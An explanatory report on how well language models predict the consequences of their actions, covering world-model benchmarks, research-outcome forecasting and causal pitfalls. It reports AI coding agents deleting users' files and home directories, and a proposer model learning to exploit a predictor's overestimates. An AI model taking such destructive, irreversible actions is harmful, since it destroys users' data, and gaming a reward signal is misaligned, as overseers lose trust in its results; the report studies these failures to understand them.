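# Can language models predict the consequences of their own actions in unfamiliar domains?

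## What it means for a language model to predict the consequences of its actions

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. By itself, it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, the software that supplies its inputs and memory, gives it tools such as a command line, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results. The textbook formula for an agent is model plus harness (*Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). An agent changes things outside the conversation, such as when it edits files, issues refunds or cancels bookings. To do that well, it needs some way to predict what its actions will lead to, including in settings that differ from its training data.

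A developer might ask an agent to free disk space, and the agent might find a 40-gigabyte folder named "cache_old". Deleting the folder might free the space, but it might also break a program that reads a file there at start-up, or destroy the only copy of something. The agent can't tell from the request which will happen, and the deletion may be irreversible, so it has to predict the effect before acting. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) reports a case of this kind from August 2026, in which a developer wanted to get rid of digital junk and the assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8.

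*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on a small version of this problem. The project contained 19 lines of code and a cleanup script that also deleted the README and the backup files. The script was short and readable, so an agent could have foreseen the damage by reading it first. Claude Code and Copilot, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, failed to prevent the loss. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, stopped to ask for permission, but it displayed only the command, not its effects.

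### State, action and transition

The vocabulary for such problems comes from control theory and reinforcement learning. The state, s, is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, whether or not the model can see it: every file on the disk, every running program and the paths it reads, every backup. The observation, o, is the part of the state that the model is shown, here perhaps a list of folder names and sizes. An action, a, is something the agent can do, such as deleting a folder. The transition function T gives the state that follows:

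s' = T(s, a)

T is a property of the computer, and the agent has at best an estimate of it. When outcomes are partly random, a probability distribution replaces the function. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes this distribution as p(s' | s, a, e), where e is the particular environment, and adds a second distribution, p(o | s, e), for what the agent observes. Since the agent rarely knows all of s, it must predict from its history h, the observations and actions so far.

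A world model is whatever lets a system predict the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Making one such prediction before acting is called next-state prediction. In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, so an early error can make all the later predictions wrong. The horizon is the number of predictions chained in this way. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, such as stopping a program, moving its data, deleting the folder, and restarting the program. An agent with a world model can test a plan by rollout before taking any of its actions.

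An agent with a sound estimate of T can still predict wrongly if it is mistaken about the current state. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to redirect $HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. The model presumably understood deletion but was wrong about where the variable pointed. Sometimes the relevant fact is hidden. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to a folder elsewhere on the disk. An agent that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder will misjudge which files a deletion will remove.

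### Four abilities that go by one name

People use "prediction" for several things an agent might do when managing disk space. It might forecast an event, such as whether the disk will fill up by Friday, which requires no action by the agent. It might predict the effect of its own action, such as what will break if it deletes a folder. It might look for a plan, such as steps that would free 40 gigabytes without breaking anything. Or it might predict its own success by estimating how likely it is to finish the job without a mistake.

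In Zhu's notation, a forecaster estimates p(o' | h), the probability of the next observation o' given the history h. An agent deciding whether to delete something needs p(o' | h, a), which also conditions on the particular action a. A forecaster is a poor guide to choosing between actions because it averages over whatever people in its data happened to do.

Planning requires searching over sequences of actions as well as predicting their consequences, so a system could predict every step correctly and still miss the one good sequence among thousands. A system can also produce the right steps without predicting anything, by following a memorised recipe. Zhu describes agents that learn by copying demonstrations and go straight from history to action, with no explicit model of how the environment responds.

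When an agent predicts whether it will succeed at cleaning up a disk, it is predicting its own ability as much as what will happen to the disk. An agent that fails three cleanup jobs in ten could give a 70% chance of success before each new job and be right on average, without estimating what any particular deletion will do.

A task-completion score is therefore weak evidence about any one of these abilities. An agent that fails the cleanup test may have mispredicted the script's effect, made no prediction, or predicted the effect correctly but found no better plan.

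### How a text predictor can contain a world model

Nobody designed the standard training of language models to estimate T. The training objective is to assign high probability to text, one token at a time:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Although the formula has no terms for states and actions, the text contains them. A forum post may show a command that deletes a folder, then a command that starts a program, then the error message. A network that assigns high probability to the right error message has learned something about what deletion does. Zhu generalizes this point to text that states a task and then alternates between observations and actions. With a single objective, the same network learns to choose actions by predicting the action tokens and learns a world model by predicting the observation tokens that follow them.

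Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, made the best-known case against relying on language models to predict consequences. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system with a separate world model. One module generates a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores them. The system then carries out the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process. LeCun argued that autoregressive language models, which generate text token by token, lack the internal variables this process needs to explore several interpretations of a situation or search for the best course of action. He also argued that their token-based method suits text but not continuous signals such as video, and that what they learn from text is "very shallow and can be disconnected from reality" because much common sense was never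 written down. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) summarized his assessment as "Fluency, but limited world model, limited planning, limited reasoning."

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, takes the opposite side with two arguments, one stronger than the other. The first is a formal argument that every language model meets the definition of a world model if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This is true but settles little, because appending a token is very different from an action like deleting a folder, and Dubois grants that the transition in this construction is trivial.

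The other argument is empirical and rests on OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the whole board from its internal activations with more than 99% accuracy, although its input never included a board. Dubois concludes that LeCun mistook the model's interface, which consists of tokens, for its internal representation. This shows that next-token training can produce a record of the state, but Othello has one fixed set of rules, so the result doesn't show what happens when the rules change.

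LeCun's objection about search is also weaker now than it was in 2022. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, can consider alternatives in text, and Dubois counts this as a longer planning horizon. A harness can also supply the search loop. Van Duijn and colleagues describe WebDreamer, a 2024 system for using websites, in which a language model proposes candidate actions, simulates the result of each and scores the results. The harness then executes the best action and repeats the process. This is close to LeCun's design, with a language model as the world model. On two sets of tasks on real websites, WebDreamer achieved relative gains of 42% and 24% over an agent that acted without simulating.

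Zhu takes a position between the two, that next-token training can teach dynamics implicitly but doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. Dubois also concedes that current language models can't do the kind of planning LeCun wants, which uses a world model to predict abstract states from actions. The remaining dispute is over how accurate the learned dynamics are and how far from the training data they hold. A separate difficulty is whether predictions learned from other people's actions carry over to the model's own.

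### Four grades of unfamiliarity

A setting is unfamiliar, or "out of distribution", when its names, rules, kind of environment or population differ from those in the training data. A model needs different abilities to handle each kind of change.

New names change only the labels and leave T the same. If the folder is called "q7" and the delete command is called "blip", a dictionary from the new words to the old ones would restore the original problem.

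When the rules are new, T may change while the labels stay the same. For example, if a system keeps deleted files for thirty days, deleting the folder frees no space today, and an agent that relies on the usual meaning of "delete" will predict the wrong result.

In a new kind of environment, the states and actions are different. For example, an agent with experience of files and commands might now control a pump, where it observes pressure readings and acts by changing valve settings.

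In a new real-world population, the cases can differ even when the names, rules and equipment stay the same. For example, a diagnostic model developed on one hospital's patients may be used at another hospital, where different diseases are common. Similarly, a language model managing files on a disk may work for a laboratory whose staff keep irreplaceable measurements in folders called "tmp", a name normally used for temporary files.

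The order does not reflect difficulty. A change of population can do great harm because the input looks normal, which makes the change harder to notice than an invented vocabulary.

It is hard to prove that any setting is new to a model whose training text included much of the public internet, on the order of ten trillion tokens by Dubois's figure. Van Duijn and colleagues observe, about models that write code to simulate puzzle worlds, that solutions to published problems may well have been in the training data. Outsiders can seldom search that data, and a search for the exact test would miss similar puzzles anyway, because a puzzle with invented names may have the same structure as many familiar ones. Researchers therefore build tests from random names, newly generated rules or material that postdates the model's training. A model that solves the original puzzle but fails a faithful relabelled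 copy was probably relying on the names, while one that solves both may have a general skill or may have recognised a similar puzzle.

### What "reliably" requires

The first requirement is accuracy, which means that the predicted state matches the actual one. But average accuracy doesn't show which predictions fail or how badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows further requirements from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering.

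One is that stated confidence should be informative, which involves two separate properties. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. Take ten tasks, of which five succeed:

- Model A gives every task 50%: perfect calibration, no discrimination.
- Model B gives the five successes 90% and the five failures 80%: perfect discrimination, poor calibration.

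A user who trusts model B's 80% answers will go ahead with five tasks that all fail. But once the user learns to accept only its 90% answers, model B is more useful than model A, whose answers can't separate good tasks from bad however the user interprets them. The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, combines both properties in a single number, so it can obscure the one a user needs. Here it favours model A, at 0.25 against 0.325 (lower is better).

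Predictions should also be stable under changes that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues reran tasks after renaming parameters, reordering data fields and rephrasing instructions, and divided the new accuracy by the old. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most lost little accuracy when the interface changed, but sensitivity to rephrasing varied widely. The interface changes were mild and cover only a small part of what "new names" can mean. The researchers also ran each task five times unchanged. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency remained low across all the models, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

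How accurately an agent must predict consequences depends on how much harm an error would do. If a correct deletion gains G and a wrong one loses L, deleting is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds L / (G + L). When gain and loss are equal, that threshold is 50%. When success saves an hour and failure loses a thousand, it is 99.9%, and the agent's confidence must be reliable at that level. Engineers in other fields set explicit limits on error. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The required reliability also rises with autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be useful when a person checks each action but unacceptable when nobody does.

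Averages are especially misleading here because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything the agent does to reach a result, as well as the result itself. An evaluator who checks only the free disk space at the end will record a success even if the agent deleted the only backup to free that space.

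## How accurately models predict what happens next

To test next-state prediction, researchers record an agent at work in a real environment. They give a model the record up to some point, plus the agent's next action, and ask it to predict what the environment will return. They then compare the prediction with what the environment actually returned. In the notation used earlier, the model receives a history h and an action a and must produce the next observation o', not the full next state.

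Such a test gives the model the true result of each step before it predicts the next, even if its last prediction was wrong. The score therefore measures accuracy on single steps and leaves out how errors build up over several steps.

### Scoring a prediction

The strictest score is exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if its text is identical to the real response. It works well where an environment has one way to phrase each result, but understates accuracy elsewhere. For example, if a game prints "You open the drawer. Inside is a brass key" and a model predicts "You open the drawer and see a brass key inside", the prediction scores zero even though it describes the correct state.

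Word-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that appear in the real response and the share of the real response's words that appear in the prediction. It can give a wrong prediction a high score. "The file was deleted" scores 0.89 against "The file was not deleted" because they differ by one word. Some researchers instead ask another language model to judge whether the prediction and the real response agree, which handles rewording better but makes the result depend on the judge.

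### Five text worlds

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reports the most systematic early test. Three of its five environments have fixed rules and a limited set of states: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (school-level science tasks) and TextWorld (text adventure games). The other two are open-ended. WebShop imitates an online shop, and StableToolBench returns the responses of many different software tools.

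The study tested seven commercial models by prompting alone, first with no examples and then with three examples of how the environment responds. It also fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models. The training data consisted of 40,000 records of GPT-4o acting in each rule-based world, 70,000 records of it acting in WebShop, and a public set of 160,000 single tool calls for StableToolBench. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent for two of the prompted models and both fine-tuned ones.

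| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |
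| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 49.3 |

Three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's score on ALFWorld, but they are too few to teach it much about how a household works. GPT-5 probably already knew much of what would happen but not how the environment would word it. The jump on TextWorld fits this explanation, since several wordings there can describe the same state and Li, Wang and colleagues treat exact match as a lower bound. The scores without examples are therefore poor evidence about what these 2025 models understood.

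After fine-tuning, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters predicted outcomes in ALFWorld with over 99% accuracy, far better than much larger prompted models. They succeeded partly because, in ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things hidden from the acting agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. An agent that comes across an unfamiliar folder gets no such description of what is inside. In TextWorld, where the full starting state was unavailable, the same models reached about 70%, though varied wording must explain some of the drop.

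In the open-ended environments, the models also needed far more data. Accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 records in the rule-based worlds, but kept improving up to roughly 70,000 in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 in StableToolBench. No prompted model matched a single StableToolBench response exactly. Their F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 6 to 14, while the fine-tuned models reached 79. These responses are hard to predict partly because they contain facts about the environment as well as consequences of the action. A model may correctly predict that a search returns a list of products but have no way to infer which products the shop stocks.

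### Whether plans made inside the model work outside it

A high single-step score doesn't guarantee that a whole plan will work. To check this, Li, Wang and colleagues let an agent attempt each task with the world model standing in for the environment, so that every response the agent saw was a prediction. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment and counted how often the task succeeded. Dividing by the agent's ordinary success rate gives the consistency ratio:

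consistency ratio = success rate of replayed plans / success rate when acting in the real environment

On WebShop, for example, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks in the real environment, while 16.5% of the plans it made inside the fine-tuned Qwen model succeeded on replay, a ratio of 0.56. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across models in the three rule-based worlds. On WebShop it was 0.67 with the Qwen model and 0.76 with the Llama model. When the researchers started the WebShop rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so most of the gap for that agent came from missing facts about the shop.

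The ratio can be high even when the agent rarely succeeds, so the success rates matter too. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 on ALFWorld with the Qwen model because it completed 7.7% of tasks both with plans made inside the model and when it acted normally. On TextWorld, it won 97% of games when it played normally. It won every game inside the Qwen model, but only 69% of those plans won the real game, because the model had accepted winning moves that the real game didn't.

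The researchers also rearranged the rooms in ALFWorld and then introduced room types absent from the training records. Success inside the world models stayed close to success in the real environment, so the models had learned more than particular floor plans. But the household's rules and vocabulary stayed the same, so the unfamiliarity was mild.

The other experiment tested world models with different agents. Those trained on GPT-4o's behaviour were often less dependable when a weaker agent used them, because weaker agents tried actions that GPT-4o rarely took. For SciWorld, Li, Wang and colleagues compared training on 4,000 records from GPT-4o with training on 1,000 records from each of four agents. For four other agents, whose behaviour appeared in neither training set, the average ratio rose from 0.83 with GPT-4o's records to 0.91 with the mixed records. Most of the rise came from GPT-4o-mini,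 which started lowest and went from 0.49 to 0.81, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The average success rate of the replayed plans hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. These results are weak evidence that varied records help agents in general.

### Terminals, apps and search engines

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) tests prediction on tasks closer to the work that agents do. Its benchmark, released in June 2026, has 2,170 samples from seven domains: calls to external tools, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. In the last three, text describes the screen. The actions came from frontier agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 in the text domains, working on established agent benchmarks, and the true responses came from real systems.

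Exact match would be hopeless here, because no model can guess the process number a computer will assign. The Qwen Team therefore sorted content into three types:

- Deterministic content, such as the result of a calculation, must match the real output.
- Content that existed before the agent arrived, such as the text of an old file, needs only the right format and a plausible value.
- Runtime details, such as timestamps, need the right format and a value in a sensible range.

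GPT-5.2 then compared each prediction with the real response and rated the prediction's format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality from 1 to 5. The benchmark rescales the average to 0–100. Two other judge models gave different scores but ranked the tested models in almost the same order.

These scoring rules suit a simulator for training other agents. They are too lenient for an agent that can delete files, since a plausible but wrong guess about what an old file contains can earn full marks and still lead the agent to destroy the only copy of something.

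The team's largest model, which they had trained to simulate environments, scored highest at 58.71, ahead of GPT-5.4 (58.25) and Claude Opus 4.6 (57.80), which had no such training. These are rubric ratings, not percentages of correct predictions, so they aren't comparable with the exact-match figures above. The gaps between domains were larger, with a best score of 70.1 for tool calls, 68.5 for software engineering and 59.2 for the terminal, but only 37.8 for web search. Factuality was the weakest of the five dimensions under all three judges. As on WebShop, the models were better at predicting how an environment responds than at predicting the facts it contains.

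The Qwen Team describe the benchmark as out of distribution because its data come from different sources than their training data, but the kinds of environment are the same. In a harder test, they took a model with no training as a simulator, gave it reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, and tested it on other domains as well. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminal data, from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tool calls. The Qwen Team conclude that the training strengthened general knowledge of how environments react. That may be partly right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps and half the rubric concerns the form of the answer, so the model may also have learned what a good simulated response looks like.

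### Letting the simulator look things up

If missing facts are the main problem, a simulator should do better when it can look them up. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, October 2026) tests this idea. Before predicting the result of an action, its simulator can send up to six read-only queries to the real environment, such as opening a file or looking up a database record, but it never carries out the action. It can also run a short program to work out the response, which avoids copying errors in long outputs.

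Choosing each query after seeing the previous answer matters a great deal. To predict whether a shop's system will accept a refund, a simulator may have to find the customer's record, which identifies an account, which points to a policy, which contains an exception. Suppose there are D such lookups and each leads to one of K possible next items. A simulator that chooses as it goes needs at most D + 1 reads. One that must pick everything in advance needs at least

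(1 − δ − 1/β) · K^D

reads, where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the length of the answer in bits. With three lookups, ten possibilities at each, a 10-bit answer and a permitted error rate of 10%, that is 4 reads against at least 800.

The researchers measured success on real tasks after the harness had used the simulator to choose a sequence of actions, so their results are indirect evidence about prediction. Across customer-service, everyday-app and office tasks, their method beat a simulator that predicted from a single prompt by an average of 40 percentage points, and the smaller of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models by 12. The comparison is cleanest when the agent produced only one candidate plan, because the harness then had nothing to choose between. In that setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 9.7% of retail customer-service tasks with the single-prompt simulator and 66.7%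 with lookups. Both versions used the same underlying model, so most of the single-prompt version's failures came from missing information.

This remedy works only when the model can safely look up the information it needs. It can look up a folder's contents or a refund policy, but not the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Machine learning experiments are well suited to testing predictions of that kind because each one takes substantial computing time. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that training even a small language model of 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a current graphics processor.

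In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated running a program as the action. AI agents had written the programs to solve 17 machine-learning tasks. The researchers gave a model the code, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, and asked it to predict the terminal output, either an error message or a training log ending in a score. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on about 497,000 such runs, more than half of which had crashed, and tested it on 1,700 other programs after removing near-duplicates.

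The fine-tuned model predicted the terminal output correctly for 77.9% of programs, according to a judge model that agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of two larger prompted models, was correct for 41.1%. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data gave 28.0%, so the fine-tuned model had learned more than retrieval. It also predicted the final score to within 5% of the true value 78.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for DeepSeek, but a baseline that used only the usual results for each task reached 55.2%. More than half of the fine-tuned model's lead over DeepSeek on scores could therefore come from learning each task's usual results, which requires no understanding of the program.

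The fine-tuned model also did better when the cause of a failure was visible in the code. It caught every syntax error, which careful reading is enough to find, and did worst on programs that ran out of time, where a correct prediction requires estimating how long training will take. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues had left out of the fine-tuning, its accuracy was 53.3% against DeepSeek's 42.1%, a lead of 11 points, compared with 37 on familiar tasks.

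*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether language models can predict how much a proposed change to a model's design or training would improve it. The study drew on 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research settings and mostly used Claude Opus 5, without fine-tuning it. It scored the predictions by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With no records to consult, the model averaged 0.51 across five settings. With records of other experiments from the same setting in its prompt, it averaged 0.77.

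Records from other settings helped less. In a separate test on five settings, they raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Two simple statistical methods did much worse with the same records. Averaging the results of the most similar experiments scored 0.36, and fitting a linear formula to all the records scored 0.25. For example, the averaging method predicted a gain in a setting called Nanochat because variants of Muon had usually helped in other settings. Muon is an optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a network during training. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036 on the team's measure. Claude, given only the description of the setting, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

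Thirteen language models were given the same test in one setting. Their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best one without. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Relevant evidence helped more than additional reasoning, as it did with the simulator that looks things up.

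Lin and colleagues then tested such a predictor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, by using its predictions to train another model, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B proposed improvements to language models and was rewarded according to the gains GPT-6 Sol predicted for them. GPT-6 Sol began with 100 records of real experiments. In the main version, the researchers periodically ran some of the proposals it had rated highest and added the results to its records. On research tasks held out of the training, they measured how often it correctly predicted which of two proposals would do better, where guessing would score 0.5.

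When its records were refreshed, the predictor's accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69. When it used the original 100 records throughout, its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.37, worse than guessing, because the proposer had learned to produce whatever the predictor overrated. For example, an optimizer change for Nanochat had a predicted gain of at least 0.7 on the team's scale but a true result of −1.46. The predictor's accuracy on past experiments did not show how accurate it would be on the proposals that its predictions encouraged.

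As recently as June 2025, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* found that OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two research ideas. A specially tuned system reached 63.6% on a set of 35 unpublished ideas. In May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reported raising the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 20.1% to 77.1% by fine-tuning it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Random guessing would score 50%, so the starting figure suggests that before fine-tuning the model often failed to give a usable answer or had a consistent bias. The increase therefore exaggerates how much the model learned about research.

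### Laboratory and social-science experiments

A model may correctly "predict" a published result because it remembers the result from its training data. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but these came from well-known economics papers, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy was due to recall. Later studies addressed this problem by using results that appeared after the models' training data ended.

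*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after 31 March 2025. Each question described an experiment's set-up and asked for the outcome as a multiple choice, a number or a free answer. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Some of the models were released near the end of 2025, so a few results may have been in their training data, which would have raised their scores. Background notes by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, while notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

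The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings. These studies include no comparable test of late-2026 models on laboratory experiments, so the result describes the previous generation.

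Models appear to predict social-science results better. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers under each condition of 70 American survey experiments. The differences between conditions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, but GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A model can therefore be a good guide to which message will work better without reliably showing whether the improvement is worth the money.

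*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well current models predict the size of effects, with the most careful safeguards against leaked results. The models read the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and forecast the results. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ended in April 2026, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers first released in May or later. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 39% lower than the benchmark's.

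Vivalt also searched talks, abstracts and news reports for earlier disclosures of results, and excluded the papers where any were found. Models had to report any result they recalled, and they did so for some of the excluded papers but none of the remaining ones. Vivalt then removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, on the assumption that these would include any leaked results. The models still beat the benchmark on the rest, so leakage seems unlikely to explain the main result.

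Each model also gave an interval meant to contain the true result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the intervals contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. This differs markedly from SciPredict's results, although the subject, the models and the way of asking were also different.

The finding may not hold for other experiments, because Vivalt kept only those with detailed plans and results that closely matched the questions, and these may be the easiest to forecast. The study compared the models with statistical benchmarks, not with human economists answering the same questions. Most of the effects were small, so a forecaster who always predicted "no effect" would often have been close. A few papers with surprising results accounted for much of the models' squared error.

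## Why predictions learned from records can fail when the model acts

A language model learns about consequences mainly from records of what people did and what happened next. These records often leave out why people chose those actions. A model can therefore predict the recorded outcomes correctly and still be wrong about what will happen when it takes the same action.

### Observed actions and imposed actions

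Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill, and its doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All (200) | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but treated patients die more often overall because most of them were already severely ill. A model trained only on treatments and outcomes would correctly predict that 33% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients die. If the hospital used those predictions to decide whom to treat, it would treat no one. That would lead to 70 deaths (35%), compared with 45 (22.5%) if it treated everyone.

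Statisticians write the first kind of prediction as P(outcome | action), the probability of an outcome among cases where someone chose the action. They write the second as P(outcome | do(action)), the probability of the outcome if someone imposes the action regardless of the usual reasons for it. With o for the outcome, a for the action and z for severity, the two are:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, z) · P(z | a)

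P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, z) · P(z)

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The first weights each group by its share of the treated patients, which gives 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 33%. The second weights each group by its share of all patients, which gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 22.5%. Severity is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome.

More records of the same kind would not help, since a million patients would give the same 33% and 20%. If the records included severity, a model could apply the second formula. But the formula would still fail if the doctors treated every severe patient, because the records would contain no untreated severe cases.

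The same problem can arise with files. People who delete a folder called "cache_old" have often checked first that nothing needs it, so the deletions in a model's training text may be mostly harmless. The same command may be more harmful when an agent runs it without checking. Zhu predicts the result of an action using p(o' | h, a), the probability of result o' given history h and action a. This prediction is reliable only if h includes whatever led people to choose that action.

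### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this confusion affects a model that imitates an expert. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew, learns that opening a box always yields a prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is 50%, because the model's choice carries no information about where the prize is.

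Their second example has five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A fairly reliable expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts by giving each arm a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it picks arm 3. If it treats that pick as the expert's, Bayes' rule raises the probability that arm 3 is best to 60% before the result is known. If arm 3 then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than at the start. An imitator that treats the pick as imposed, rather than as evidence, updates only on the missing payout and lowers the probability from 20% to 8%.

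Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with twenty rounds per run. The imitator that treated its own picks as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the other version was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of every run. These results illustrate the problem, but three runs are too few to measure how common it is.

Language models can treat their own guesses as evidence because the text they write goes into the same context as the text they receive. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that names Maxwell as the author of a passage. At the next step, its input includes that guess, and the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

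The effect is small when observations reveal the hidden facts. An agent that reads a folder's contents before deleting it has less need to infer what the folder held from its own decision to delete it. Training can also reduce the effect. Ortega and colleagues proposed letting the model act, then correcting it with the action an expert would have taken in that situation. This needs an expert who can respond to the model's choices, so stored demonstrations are not enough.

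Reinforcement learning is another way to address the problem, because the model learns from the results of actions it chose without the expert's hidden knowledge. Zhu also expects interaction to strengthen what models learn from text. Agents trained this way should therefore be less affected by the problem than agents trained only by imitation, at least in environments like those they trained in.

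### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

Even when nothing is hidden, a model can also fail by learning a shortcut that predicts familiar data well but doesn't match the rule that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters, using only sequences of positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had never seen, it predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

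Newton's law of gravitation would give the same predictions, and it would also give the force on each planet. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to predict forces, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. All were wrong, and three didn't include distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was feasible.

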